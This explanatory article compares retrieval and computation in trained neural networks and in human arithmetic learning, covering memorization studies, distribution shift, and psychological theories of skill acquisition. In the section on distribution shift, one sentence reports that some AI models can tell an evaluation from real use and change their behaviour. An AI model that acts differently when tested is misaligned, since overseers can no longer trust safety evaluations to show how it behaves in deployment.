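# Retrieval versus computation in trained neural networks, and what it predicts about behaviour outside the training distribution

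## What do retrieval and computation mean, and why does the difference matter on new inputs?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. When a trained network gives a right answer, it may have retrieved that answer, or the answer to a very similar input, from what it stored during training. It may also have computed the answer by carrying out steps that follow the rule of the task, which would work just as well on inputs that weren't in the training data. Psychologists have studied both routes in people for decades, often with arithmetic. Researchers now study how a single neural network combines the two, and what that implies for inputs unlike the training data.

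Addition makes the difference easy to see. There are 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. One pupil has a table of all 100 and looks each one up. Another knows the carrying procedure. On those 100 sums both pupils score perfectly, and no amount of testing on them will tell the pupils apart. Then the teacher asks for 36 + 59. The table has no entry. The procedure gives 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95. (The procedure leans on the table, since something has to supply 6 + 9 = 15. A lot of real computation is like this: a sequence of steps, some of which are themselves remembered.)

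Retrieval means producing an answer from something stored for that item or a close match, without carrying out the steps that would derive it. Computation means producing an answer by steps that depend on the rule of the task and would work for items never stored. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) gives the nearest-neighbour method as the standard example of a memorizing algorithm. This method answers a new case by finding the most similar stored cases and copying their label, so it always gives an answer, right or wrong. Language models sometimes behave this way with brainteasers. According to the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, when researchers made a familiar puzzle much simpler, models often gave the memorized answer to the original.

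A heuristic lies between the two. It is a partial rule that works on a range of inputs and is wrong outside it. For example, a pupil who adds column by column but never carries gets 68 for 23 + 45, which is right, and 85 for 36 + 59, which should be 95. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 55 add up to nine or less, so the pupil gets 55 percent of all two-digit sums right and is ten too low on the rest. The pupil would get a perfect score on a test with no carries.

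Engineers also use "retrieval" to describe a system that searches an outside collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers it at length. Retrieval as defined above happens inside the learner, with no search engine or database.

### How a language model stores and learns

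A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Training adjusts them to reduce errors, and they normally stay fixed when the network is used afterwards. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process text in small pieces called tokens. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the model can use earlier words when it processes a later one. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at each position separately.

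The feed-forward part looks a good deal like a lookup table. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets out the usual reading, in which each unit *i* has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, and the output for an input *x* is

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The better the input matches a unit's key, the more of that unit's value goes into the output. It is tempting to conclude that feed-forward layers retrieve and attention computes. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a division not far from that, with attention passing information about the sequence to feed-forward layers that hold the memories. But whether knowledge sits mainly in the feed-forward layers or in attention is still in dispute, and *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) lists the two as rival hypotheses. The formula doesn't settle it either.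 A unit whose key matches "the final digits add up to more than nine" would be a useful part of a carrying procedure.

Recall inside a transformer also takes more than one lookup. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched two open models for the smallest sets of layers that suffice to recall a fact about a person or thing. Recall took several necessary steps, though most of the layers could be left out. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers have no built-in lookup and have to simulate one through computation. They added a large lookup table indexed by short runs of tokens. With total size held constant, their models did best when the table took roughly 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive on any given token. An ordinary transformer is therefore always computing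 in a literal sense, and the difference between retrieval and computation is whether the answer depends on an entry for the particular item or on the rule of the task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, usually by predicting each next token. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and training rewards the better ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Many recent models also write a chain of thought before answering, which is intermediate reasoning that breaks a problem into smaller steps.

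All of these training stages change the parameters, and learning stored in the parameters is called in-weights learning. During in-context learning, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, the parameters stay frozen and only the model's internal states change as it reads the prompt. For example, a model can learn an invented code from three examples in a prompt and apply it to a fourth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whatever a model learns this way is lost between calls unless someone puts it back in the prompt. In-weights learning is not the same as retrieval, since parameters can hold a procedure as well as a fact.

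### Networks that generalize can also memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that image classifiers can generalize well even though they are able to memorize arbitrary data, contrary to the classical view in learning theory. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. A frog might now be labelled a truck, and the labels no longer depended on what the pictures showed. They then trained ordinary networks on this data with unchanged settings.

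The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. One of them, a version of the Inception design, reached 100 percent on the training images and 9.78 percent on the test images, where guessing gives 10 percent. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100 percent on the training images, but scored 85.75 percent on the test images. The networks could still fit the labels when random pixels replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned the task or only memorised the training examples.

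In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels, which the networks could only memorize. The networks came to agree on the training images, but on unseen images they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as each grew more confident. Their confidence therefore didn't indicate that they had stored anything relevant to the new images. These networks had no real rule to learn, so the result may exaggerate what happens in practice.

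Even this pure memorization was not a table of separate entries. In such a table, the number of times a network has to see an image before memorizing its label should not depend on how many other images are in the set. Attri and Guth found that the number falls as the set grows, though they do not know why. Their fitted curve for random labels implies close to 60 presentations per image with about 3,000 images, and about 36 with the full 50,000.

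Most real tasks mix rules with exceptions. English speakers can derive "jumped" from "jump", but they have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) model this mixture mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A fixed rule labels a share 1 − ε of the training examples, and coin flips label the rest. The learner isn't told which are which. Separate tests measure how well it recalls the coin-flip labels and how well it applies the rule to new inputs. A model with enough spare capacity can do well on both, depending on how its designers set it up. So a network that memorizes may well also be generalizing, and vice versa.

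### Degrees of retrieval in one model

"Paris is the capital of France" is hard to classify as strictly retrieval or computation. A model must have stored the fact, because no rule would produce it, yet the model can use it in sentences it never saw. Stored facts can still be limited to one direction. Berglund and colleagues found that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a result that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses.

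Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such degrees in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method starts from how sharply a model's error, averaged over many inputs, rises as the weights move slightly in a given direction. The average error rises steeply in directions that matter for many inputs and stays nearly flat in directions that matter for only a few. They removed the flat directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and checked how much of each ability remained.

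| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text word for word | 3–16% |

The tasks at either end of the scale are the expected ones, but mathematics unexpectedly lost more than factual recall did. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but got the last addition wrong, giving 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized its sums or exact calculation needs narrow, specialised mechanisms that the edit destroyed. If the second explanation is right, the scale measures how specialised a mechanism is, which is related to retrieval but not the same thing.

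### Five ways an input can be new

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a learner had in training and those it now meets, and researchers call the new inputs out-of-distribution. How much a shift hurts depends on the strategy and on what changed. Take a learner who has practised some of the two-digit sums:

| What changes | Example | Stored answers | Carrying procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
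| New items | 36 + 59, left out of practice | No entry, or a neighbour's answer | Works |
| New wording | "What do thirty-six and fifty-nine make?" | May fail to match | Works once the learner has recognised the numbers |
| Longer problems | 36,482 + 59,177 | No entry | Works, with more chances to slip |
| A changed rule | Hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 | Old answer, 14 | Old answer, 14 |
| A changed situation | The same sum at a shop till and not in a test | Depends on what the learner tied to the test | Depends on the same thing |

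Statisticians divide shifts more coarsely, into covariate shift and concept shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and right answer the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. New items, new wording and longer problems are all covariate shifts, where computation has an advantage over retrieval. A changed rule is a concept shift, and computation gives no protection against it, because a learner that correctly applies the old rule will get wrong answers under the new one. The survey's example is a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.

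Wording can matter even when it should be irrelevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviewed evidence up to late 2025, notes that adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can significantly lower models' accuracy. A changed situation is harder to classify because the request may stay the same while only its surroundings differ. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This may be the most troublesome of the five shifts for safety testing.

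Researchers often test whether a model retrieves or computes by giving it longer problems than it saw in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, counting an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. Ordinary transformers struggle with this unless they are given explicit hints about digit positions. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues from such failures that a model with 95 percent accuracy on addition has not learned addition at all.

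That seems too strict. A learner who carries correctly but slips on one column in 200 will get about 90 percent of 20-digit sums right and about 74 percent of 60-digit sums. Both retrieval and slightly unreliable computation would make accuracy fall on longer problems, so the pattern of the decline is more informative than the fact that accuracy declines.

A right answer doesn't show which procedure produced it either. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) examined a network trained to imitate insertion sort, a method that puts a list in order one element at a time. By the fourth step, the network's internal state contained the sorted list for 32 of 64 test lists. True insertion sort finished none of them before step 14, so the network had found some shortcut. A redesigned network that kept closer to the real steps, trained on lists of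 16 elements, sorted lists of 64 and 128 without error, but it needed extra supervision built for this one algorithm.

### What the mixture implies for accuracy

A learner's strategy mixture is the share of inputs, or of the evidence behind one answer, that it handles by retrieval, heuristics and computation. In the simplest case there are no heuristics and each answer comes from a single strategy. If the learner retrieves on a share *p* of inputs and computes on the rest, then

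accuracy = p × (retrieval accuracy) + (1 − p) × (computation accuracy)

Suppose the learner uses retrieval on 60 percent of items (p = 0.6) and computation on the rest. In training, retrieval is right 98 percent of the time and computation 92 percent, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.956. On new items, retrieval can only find near matches, and its accuracy drops to 25 percent. If the learner keeps retrieving at the same rate, its overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.518, compared with 0.92 if it always uses computation.

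The two outcomes come from the same learner with the same abilities. They differ only in strategy selection, the process that determines which strategy controls the answer to a given input. Fallback means switching to computation when retrieval finds nothing reliable. It can be partial. For example, a learner that switches on a random half of the items it would otherwise have retrieved scores 0.719. Predicting performance on new inputs therefore requires knowing how the learner selects strategies as well as what is in its mixture. The same calculation applies to safety behaviour if we count correctly refused harmful requests instead of right answers.

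We can't get the missing information from the training score. A second learner might retrieve on only a tenth of inputs, again with 98 percent accuracy, and compute on the rest with 95.3 percent accuracy. Its training score would also be 0.956, the same as the first learner's. On the new items, with retrieval accuracy down to 25 percent and no fallback, it would score 0.883, compared with 0.518 for the first learner.

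## How do people move from working an answer out to remembering it?

Practice usually shifts a learner's mixture of retrieval and computation towards retrieval. Children who are learning to add often count, which can take ten seconds or more for a single sum. Adults tend to answer the same sum in about a second, and most say they remember the answer. Psychologists have two main theories of how practice causes this shift. In one, memory and computation both run on every problem, and the faster one supplies the answer. In the other, a person can complete only one of them at a time.

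### Each solved problem leaves a trace

The first of these is instance theory. In Logan's (1988) *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, a beginner has only an algorithm, a general procedure that is good enough for the task, such as counting. Running the algorithm is computation. Each time the beginner attends to a problem and answers it, memory stores a separate record, called an instance or trace, that includes the problem, the goal and the answer. When the same problem comes up again, retrieval of all its traces begins at the same time as the algorithm, and whichever finishes first determines the answer.

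In this theory neither the algorithm nor the recall of any one trace gets faster with practice. There are simply more traces, and the more there are, the better the chance that one of them comes back quickly. Suppose that S(t) is the probability that a given trace has not come back by time *t*. If *n* traces run independently, the probability that none of them has come back is S(t) multiplied by itself *n* times. Logan works this out for the Weibull distribution, which can resemble real response times, with a sharp start and a long tail of slow responses. For a Weibull distribution with scale *a* and shape *c*,

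S(t) = exp[−(t/a)^c]

and for the fastest of *n* traces

S(t)^n = exp[−n(t/a)^c] = exp[−(t / (a·n^(−1/c)))^c]

The second line is another Weibull distribution with the same shape, but its scale, mean and standard deviation are all multiplied by n^(−1/c).

Take a shape of 2 and a scale of 4 seconds. The mean recall time is then 0.886 × 4/√n seconds. If the algorithm always takes exactly 2 seconds, the race goes like this:

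| Traces | Mean time for recall alone | How often recall beats the algorithm | Mean time with both running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No recall | 0% | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 3.5 s | 22% | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 1.8 s | 63% | 1.5 s |
| 16 | 0.9 s | 98% | 0.9 s |

Recall from a single trace is slow on average, but its time varies so much that it still finishes before the algorithm on about one attempt in five. On the other attempts, the algorithm produces the answer before the slower recall finishes. The average time for a race with one trace is therefore shorter than for either process alone.

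The table also shows the diminishing returns that psychologists call the power law of practice. Each halving of the recall time takes four times as many traces. Researchers have found such curves in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, and most theories of skill before Logan's had to predict them to be taken seriously. The derivation covers only races among traces, so the algorithm should distort the curve early in practice. In Logan's simulations, the distortion was small enough that power curves still fitted well.

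Logan's theory predicted, as other theories did not, that the standard deviation of response times should fall along with the mean, with the same exponent. Logan tested this by asking 24 people to judge whether strings of four letters were English words. Ten words and ten non-words appeared 16 times each, while other blocks used new strings every time. People sped up much more on the repeated strings than on the new ones, so most of what they learned was about particular strings. Curves with the same exponent for the mean and the standard deviation fitted the data almost as well as curves with separate exponents.

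Logan looked for the separate traces in another experiment. Some people answered the same question about a string every time they saw it. Others alternated between judging whether it was a word and whether it was pronounceable. Among those who started with the word question, the alternating group gained less from repetition. Yet when Logan later asked how often each string had appeared, the alternating group was about as accurate as the other group. They had apparently stored the traces but could not make full use of them, because a trace helps only if it fits the current goal.

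### Counting through the alphabet

The best-known test of the theory is alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true (C is two letters after A). Adults know the alphabet but have no stored answers to these problems, so they begin by counting letter by letter, much as children do with numbers. Each step adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to their response time. This extra time per step, known as the slope, is therefore a sign of counting. Someone who counts takes longer on A + 5 than on A + 2, but the difference may disappear once they remember both answers.

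Logan's participants practised 80 equations made from ten letters and the digits 2 to 5, seeing each one 72 times over 12 sessions. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the mean and standard deviation of response times fell together reasonably well. For 5, the learning curve broke at around the 24th presentation and then fell faster. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. Logan, who had tried the task as a pilot subject, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Memory traces that accumulate automatically don't explain deliberate memorization, and Logan had to allow for a second, more efficient kind of memory to fit the data.

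### One strategy at a time

In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) kept the shift from algorithm to memory but rejected the race. In the component power laws theory, both strategies may begin on a problem but only one can be completed, because each step of an algorithm is itself an act of recall. For instance, someone who subtracts 4 from 17 has to remember that the answer is 13. If people can finish only one recall at a time, they can't complete that step and recall the final answer at the same time. The first step of the algorithm therefore competes with direct recall, and whichever wins suppresses the other. Rickard also replaced the separate traces with a single record for each problem, which practice strengthens.

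If a person uses the algorithm on a share *P* of attempts, then

mean time = P × (algorithm time) + (1 − P) × (retrieval time)

This average always lies between the averages of the two strategies, whereas the average for a race can be faster than both. With four traces in the example above, retrieval averages 1.8 seconds and the algorithm takes 2. A person who chose between them by tossing a coin would average 1.9 seconds, while the race would average 1.5. The theory also predicts that the power law will hold within each strategy but not for the task as a whole, because the overall curve should bend where people switch strategies. The bend should be largest when the algorithm is much slower than memory.

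To test this, Rickard invented pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, a participant subtracts the first number from the second (17 − 4 = 13), adds 1 (14) and adds the result to the second number (17 + 14 = 31). Half the problems left out the last number, as in 4 # 17 = __, and the other half left out the middle one, as in 4 # __ = 31, which needs a related four-step procedure. Eighteen participants each practised 12 problems, once in each of 90 blocks. After a third of the problems, they reported whether they had used the algorithm, retrieved the answer or done something else.

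By about block 60, participants reported retrieval on nearly every trial. On 41 percent of the items, the participant switched suddenly, using the algorithm up to some point and only retrieval afterwards. On most of the other items, participants went back and forth between the two for just a few blocks. Rickard asked about each item only once in every three blocks, so he could have missed a brief return to the algorithm. The group average climbs gradually because different people switch on different items at different times, so a smooth average curve is weak evidence that any one learner changed smoothly.

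The overall response times deviated from a power curve, as Rickard had predicted, and the deviation disappeared when he separated the trials by strategy. But his model's overall fit was no better than instance theory's, even though it had nine adjustable parameters instead of five.

Another participant never switched to retrieval, and their times followed an ordinary power curve with no bend. They were among the fastest at the start and the slowest of all 19 at the end. Their algorithm had become faster with practice, which the strict version of instance theory doesn't allow, but it was still slower than the other participants' retrieval.

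A second experiment used alphabet arithmetic with the digits 3, 5 and 7. Rickard's theory fitted slightly better, with ten adjustable parameters rather than fifteen. More tellingly, 21 participants moved to retrieval at the same rate for all three digits, reporting it on 79 to 80 percent of trials for each. If the whole count raced against memory, people should have switched to retrieval sooner for 7 than for 3, because counting seven letters takes longer. In Rickard's theory, only the first step competes with memory, and that step is about equally hard whatever the digit.

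### Do people ever do both at once?

Compton and Logan (1991) looked for the race more directly, by asking people doing alphabet arithmetic which strategy they had used. As Rickard recounts, participants said they had counted on 20 percent of the trials, remembered on 56 percent, and done both at the same time on 24 percent. Reports of doing both came mostly in the middle of the transition from counting to remembering, when a race would be closest. But in a follow-up with more options, such as trying to remember and then counting, reports of doing both at once fell to 9 percent, and about half the participants never made one. Rickard suspects people chose "both" when they weren't sure what they had done.

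Rickard also notes that Delaney and colleagues had independently concluded that the power law applies to each strategy and not to the task overall. In some of the relevant experiments, people saw a two-digit arithmetic problem and had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to retrieve or calculate the answer. A separate learning curve for each strategy predicted individual solution times better than a single curve in all 46 comparisons. These people also switched strategy more often than Rickard's did, two or three times per problem on average, so the move to retrieval evidently isn't always a single switch, even where each answer comes from one strategy.

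For tasks with a long algorithm, the evidence favours Rickard's account over a simple race. It suggests that a practised person's average performance mixes trials where they work the answer out with trials where they remember it, and that the share of each kind matters as much as the speed of either. The evidence doesn't rule out parallel processing, since Rickard's own theory has both strategies starting together.

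### What happens on problems people haven't practised

Psychologists often follow training with a transfer test, which uses unpractised items to find out whether people learned a rule or only the practised items. This is the human counterpart of testing a network out of distribution. A person who relies on stored answers should do badly on the new items unless they can still use the algorithm. Instance theory implies that they can, because practice adds memory traces without changing the algorithm. Logan points out that adults, for example, can still add by counting.

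Logan and Klapp (1991) trained eight people for 12 sessions on equations from one half of the alphabet. The slope fell from 486 milliseconds per step in the first session to 45 in the 12th, according to Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*. In a 13th session, the participants worked on the other half of the alphabet. Their responses became much slower and the slope rose again to about 400 milliseconds, as Logan reports. They were counting again, nearly as slowly as beginners, because the training had taught them a set of answers and very little about alphabet arithmetic in general.

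Rickard's transfer test also included old problems in a new format. Someone who had practised 4 # 17 = __ might now see 4 # __ = 31, which uses the same three numbers.

| Problems at test | Example | Errors | Strategy on most trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 4 # 17 = __ | 2.4% | Retrieval |
| Reformatted | 4 # __ = 31 | 25.0% | Algorithm |
| New | 5 # 12 = __ | 28.4% | Algorithm |

The difference between the reformatted and the new problems was too small to be reliable. Answering 4 # 17 correctly dozens of times therefore helped little or not at all once a different number was missing. Rickard concludes that the stored link runs only from problem to answer, much like the facts that language models can recall in only one direction.

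On most trials with reformatted and new problems, participants reported going back to the algorithm, which they could still use after a few days of hardly needing it. New problems took about 8 seconds at first, against roughly 2 seconds for practised problems that participants retrieved. The error rate on new problems was also well above the 10.9 percent that the same people had averaged in their first session. Part of that increase may be loss of skill, and part may come from the instruction sheet, which participants probably consulted early on and had less reason to look at by the end. The comparison can't separate the two, but it does show that a fallback can be available and still be unreliable.

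Rickard's times also show how much practice sped up the algorithm itself. Computing an answer took about 13 seconds at the start of training, about 3.6 seconds on the last practised problems that people were still computing, and 8 seconds on new problems. So part of the improvement carried over to any pound arithmetic problem, and part was specific to the practised problems. This is a rough estimate, since the problems that people kept computing longest may have been unusual. Computation can therefore be partly item-specific too, and a person who always computes may still slow down on new inputs.

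The test also changed how people handled familiar problems, which neither theory predicts. In the last practice session, they had used the algorithm on fewer than 1 percent of trials. When unfamiliar problems appeared alongside the practised ones, they used it on about 10 percent of trials with practised problems, and retrieval slowed from around 1.2 seconds to 2. So the mix of strategies people use on familiar problems alone may differ from the mix they use when those problems appear among unfamiliar ones.

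### Is it memory or very fast counting?

Some psychologists argue that fast answers with little or no slope, which we have so far assumed come from memory, may come from counting that has become too fast to notice. The argument goes back to a 1972 study of simple addition by Groen and Parkman. As Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) report in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, first-graders in that study took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, and adults took about 20 milliseconds longer. Groen and Parkman thought 20 milliseconds was too fast for counting. They suggested that adults retrieve the answer 95 percent of the time and count at a child's pace the other 5 percent, which would average about 20 milliseconds per unit.

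Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) asked adults to add numbers from 1 to 4 and found that response times rose steadily, by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total. They proposed that adults move very quickly along something like a mental number line. The whole movement would fit within a single focus of attention, which can hold about four items, so people would experience it as remembering. This would be compressed counting, a procedure that practice has made fast without turning it into a stored answer.

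Uittenhove and colleagues extended the test to 90 adults and all 81 sums of numbers from 1 to 9. Times increased steadily with the size of the numbers even on small sums that people said they had retrieved, but only when both numbers were 4 or less. Times for the other small sums were compatible with retrieval. The case for compressed counting is therefore limited to the smallest sums, but it raises a wider problem for experiments that ask people what they did, because people may sincerely report remembering when they have counted. Reports about pound arithmetic are probably less vulnerable to this, because it is hard to believe that someone could go through three steps with two-digit numbers without noticing.

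Thevenot and colleagues then took the argument back to alphabet arithmetic. They pointed out that Logan and Klapp's final slope of 45 milliseconds included problems with the digit 5, which people seem to have memorized on purpose. Without those problems, the slope is about 125 milliseconds, close to the time people need to recite each letter of the alphabet. They also trained 19 people for 25 sessions, about twice as long as the original study. For the digits 2 to 4, the slope fell from 536 milliseconds to 286 after 12 sessions and 217 after 25, still far from zero.

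Individual results varied widely. Six participants kept slowing down as the digit grew, with an average slope of 265 milliseconds at the end, which looks like counting. Another six began to answer problems with 5 faster than problems with 4, and three of them later answered problems with 4 faster than problems with 3, as though they were memorizing the hardest problems first. The remaining seven showed no consistent pattern. In a second experiment the digits went up to 6, and the drop in time moved to 6. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice speeds up the algorithm and does not replace it with retrieval.

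That conclusion is stronger than their slopes can support. Groen and Parkman's reasoning applies here too. A person who counted at the original 536 milliseconds per step on 40 percent of trials, and retrieved the answer on the rest, would have an average slope of 214 milliseconds. Thevenot and colleagues observed almost exactly this slope, and they allow that people may mix strategies. Logan and Klapp also had a result that is hard to explain if practice only makes counting faster. When they combined practised letters with new digits, the slopes were as steep as for letters that participants had never practised, even though faster counting from the practised letters should have helped.

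Researchers can test whether people are counting, without relying on their reports, by checking whether practice on one problem helps with another. If someone counts from B to G to solve B + 5, that practice should also help with B + 3, because the count passes through E. Psychologists at the University of Saskatchewan first checked that this happens. They had 48 people solve such problems only six times each, so that most would still be counting, and then gave them related problems. People answered those that began with a practised letter 282 milliseconds faster than comparable problems from other parts of the alphabet. In a second experiment with another 48 people, the gain was 411 milliseconds. Both gains had disappeared by the second test block, as people got faster at the comparison problems.

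The same group then looked for this transfer in ordinary addition, using earlier data from 172 people. They compared how quickly people answered small sums such as 6 + 1 with and without a related sum, such as 6 + 3, shortly before. In the first block, people took 736 milliseconds on average in both cases. They were 33 milliseconds faster when the same sums were repeated in a second block. Practice therefore sped up the repeated sums but not related ones, as expected if people were retrieving the answers.

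This is fairly good evidence against ordinary counting, but weaker evidence against compressed counting. In the alphabet task, each step took around half a second, which left a lot of room for improvement. If a step takes only 20 milliseconds, a proportionate gain would be a few milliseconds, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The comparison also included sums with numbers above 4, for which Uittenhove and colleagues don't claim that people count. Retrieval is the better explanation for those larger sums, but the dispute over sums like 2 + 3 is still open.

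## How do people decide whether to remember or to work it out?

Neither Logan's race nor Rickard's competition between strategies requires people to judge whether they know an answer. Other psychologists have looked for such a judgement, which people might make before or while they try to remember. Their explanations differ most on problems that are new but look familiar.

### Trying memory first

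Siegler and Shrager proposed the best-known model in a 1984 chapter, *Strategy Choices in Addition and Subtraction*. In their model, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, including wrong ones. For example, 5 + 3 may be linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as 8. The strengths of these links make up the problem's distribution of associations. The distribution is peaked if one answer has most of the strength, and flat if several answers share it.

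The model answers a problem in four steps:

1. It draws one answer at random, and stronger answers are more likely to come up.
2. It compares the answer's strength with a confidence criterion, which is the minimum strength for stating an answer.
3. If the answer passes, the model states it. Otherwise it may draw again, and if nothing passes, it counts.
4. It strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it stated, whether or not that answer was right.

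Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, gives 2 + 1 as an example of a peaked distribution, with 0.80 of the strength on the answer 3. The other strengths in this table are only illustrative.

| | 2 + 1 (peaked) | 3 + 5 (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the right answer | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Strengths of wrong answers | Four at 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Chance of stating the first answer drawn, criterion 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
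| Chance of stating an answer within two draws | 96% | 0% |

With the same criterion, the child nearly always remembers the answer to 2 + 1 and always counts to get 3 + 5. The child doesn't need to know that 3 + 5 is harder, because the flat distribution is enough to make the child count.

Counting then changes the distribution, and children who count more accurately can stop counting sooner. Suppose the child counts 3 + 5 twenty times, and each answer adds 0.1 to the strength of its link. If 18 of the counts give 8, the link to 8 grows from 0.25 to 2.05 out of a total of 3, or 68 percent, which is enough to pass the criterion. A child who got 8 on only 12 of the 20 counts would reach 48 percent and go on counting.

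This also explains some typical errors. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too many or too few, which gives 36 or 28. Siegler reports that children, and adults under time pressure, make the same kinds of error when they retrieve products from memory. Children who are accurate with strategies such as counting also retrieve more correct answers, although a child who is good at arithmetic might do well at both for other reasons.

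A learner like this should be fairly safe on a completely new problem, because no answer has a strong enough link to pass the criterion, so the learner counts. The danger is a criterion that is too low. If it were 0.18 instead of 0.5, the child would state the first answer drawn for 3 + 5 on 65 percent of attempts, and 62 percent of those answers would be wrong.

### Several strategies for years

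When Siegler asked first- and second-graders how they had solved each addition problem, the children described five approaches, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number, saying "6, 7, 8, 9" for 3 + 6, on only 36 percent of trials. Psychologists had thought that children this age added by counting up in this way and that older children retrieved the answer. Average solution times seemed to confirm this because they rose steadily with the smaller number, but the averages combined trials solved by different strategies, as in Rickard's experiments. When children reported counting up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86 percent of the variance in solution times. It never accounted for as much as 40 percent when they reported another strategy.

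Psychologists call this pattern overlapping waves. Each strategy becomes more common and then less common over the years, overlapping with others that do the same. Siegler and Campbell point out in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures* that a child may also switch strategies within a few minutes.

Many people never switch completely to retrieval. In *Individual Differences in Addition Strategy Choice*, Rhodes, Lukowski and colleagues (2018) studied 376 people aged 11 to 18 and found that some still relied on counting and that those who did also struggled with mathematics more broadly. Canadian university students use procedures on up to 40 percent of basic additions, according to a doctoral thesis by Metcalfe (2010).

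Siegler's 1988 simulation includes more than one way of counting. It first chooses a strategy, with a probability that depends on how fast and accurate each one has been on that problem and on problems in general. For 9 + 1, counting up from 9 takes a tenth as many counts as starting from one. For 5 + 5, counting up from 5 takes half as many, but young children find it harder to start from a number other than one. The simulation therefore learns to count up from the larger number for 9 + 1 but to start from one for 5 + 5, as children often do. On a new problem, the choice depends only on how fast and accurate each strategy has been in general.

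Shrager and Siegler (1998), in *SCADS*, report that a later simulation also discovers strategies, and that it finds the same ones as children do, in the same order, without trial and error. It applies a new strategy narrowly at first, and more broadly after challenging problems.

Siegler and Jenkins had seen something similar in children aged 4 and 5 who practised addition for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered how to count up from the larger number. The researchers then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, children's use of the new strategy rose from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which they counted, and they kept using it when ordinary problems returned. So learners can know a procedure that works on many problems but use it on only a few until their old strategy takes too much effort.

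### Adults who can remember but often don't

Hecht (2006), in *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic*, compared what undergraduates could retrieve with what they chose to retrieve. They could use any strategy on some trials and had no choice on others. The students fell into three groups. Good retrievers could consistently retrieve almost all the answers. Not-so-good retrievers retrieved fewer correct answers whether or not they had a choice. Perfectionists retrieved successfully much less often when they had a choice than when they didn't.

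The perfectionists evidently knew answers they preferred not to rely on. In Siegler and Shrager's model, a high confidence criterion would have this effect. Rhodes and colleagues describe perfectionists as people who often count to check a retrieved answer, whereas "not-so-good" students state whatever comes to mind. Hecht concludes that models such as SCADS need to include these differences between adults. Two people with the same stored answers can use quite different mixes of strategies. Forcing someone to retrieve shows what they can remember, but they may not normally answer that way.

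### Choosing by familiarity

In Siegler and Shrager's model, people find out whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it. But people often have a sense of whether they know something before the answer comes to mind, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter (1992) argue in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* that this feeling depends on how familiar the parts of the question are, not on first partly retrieving the answer.

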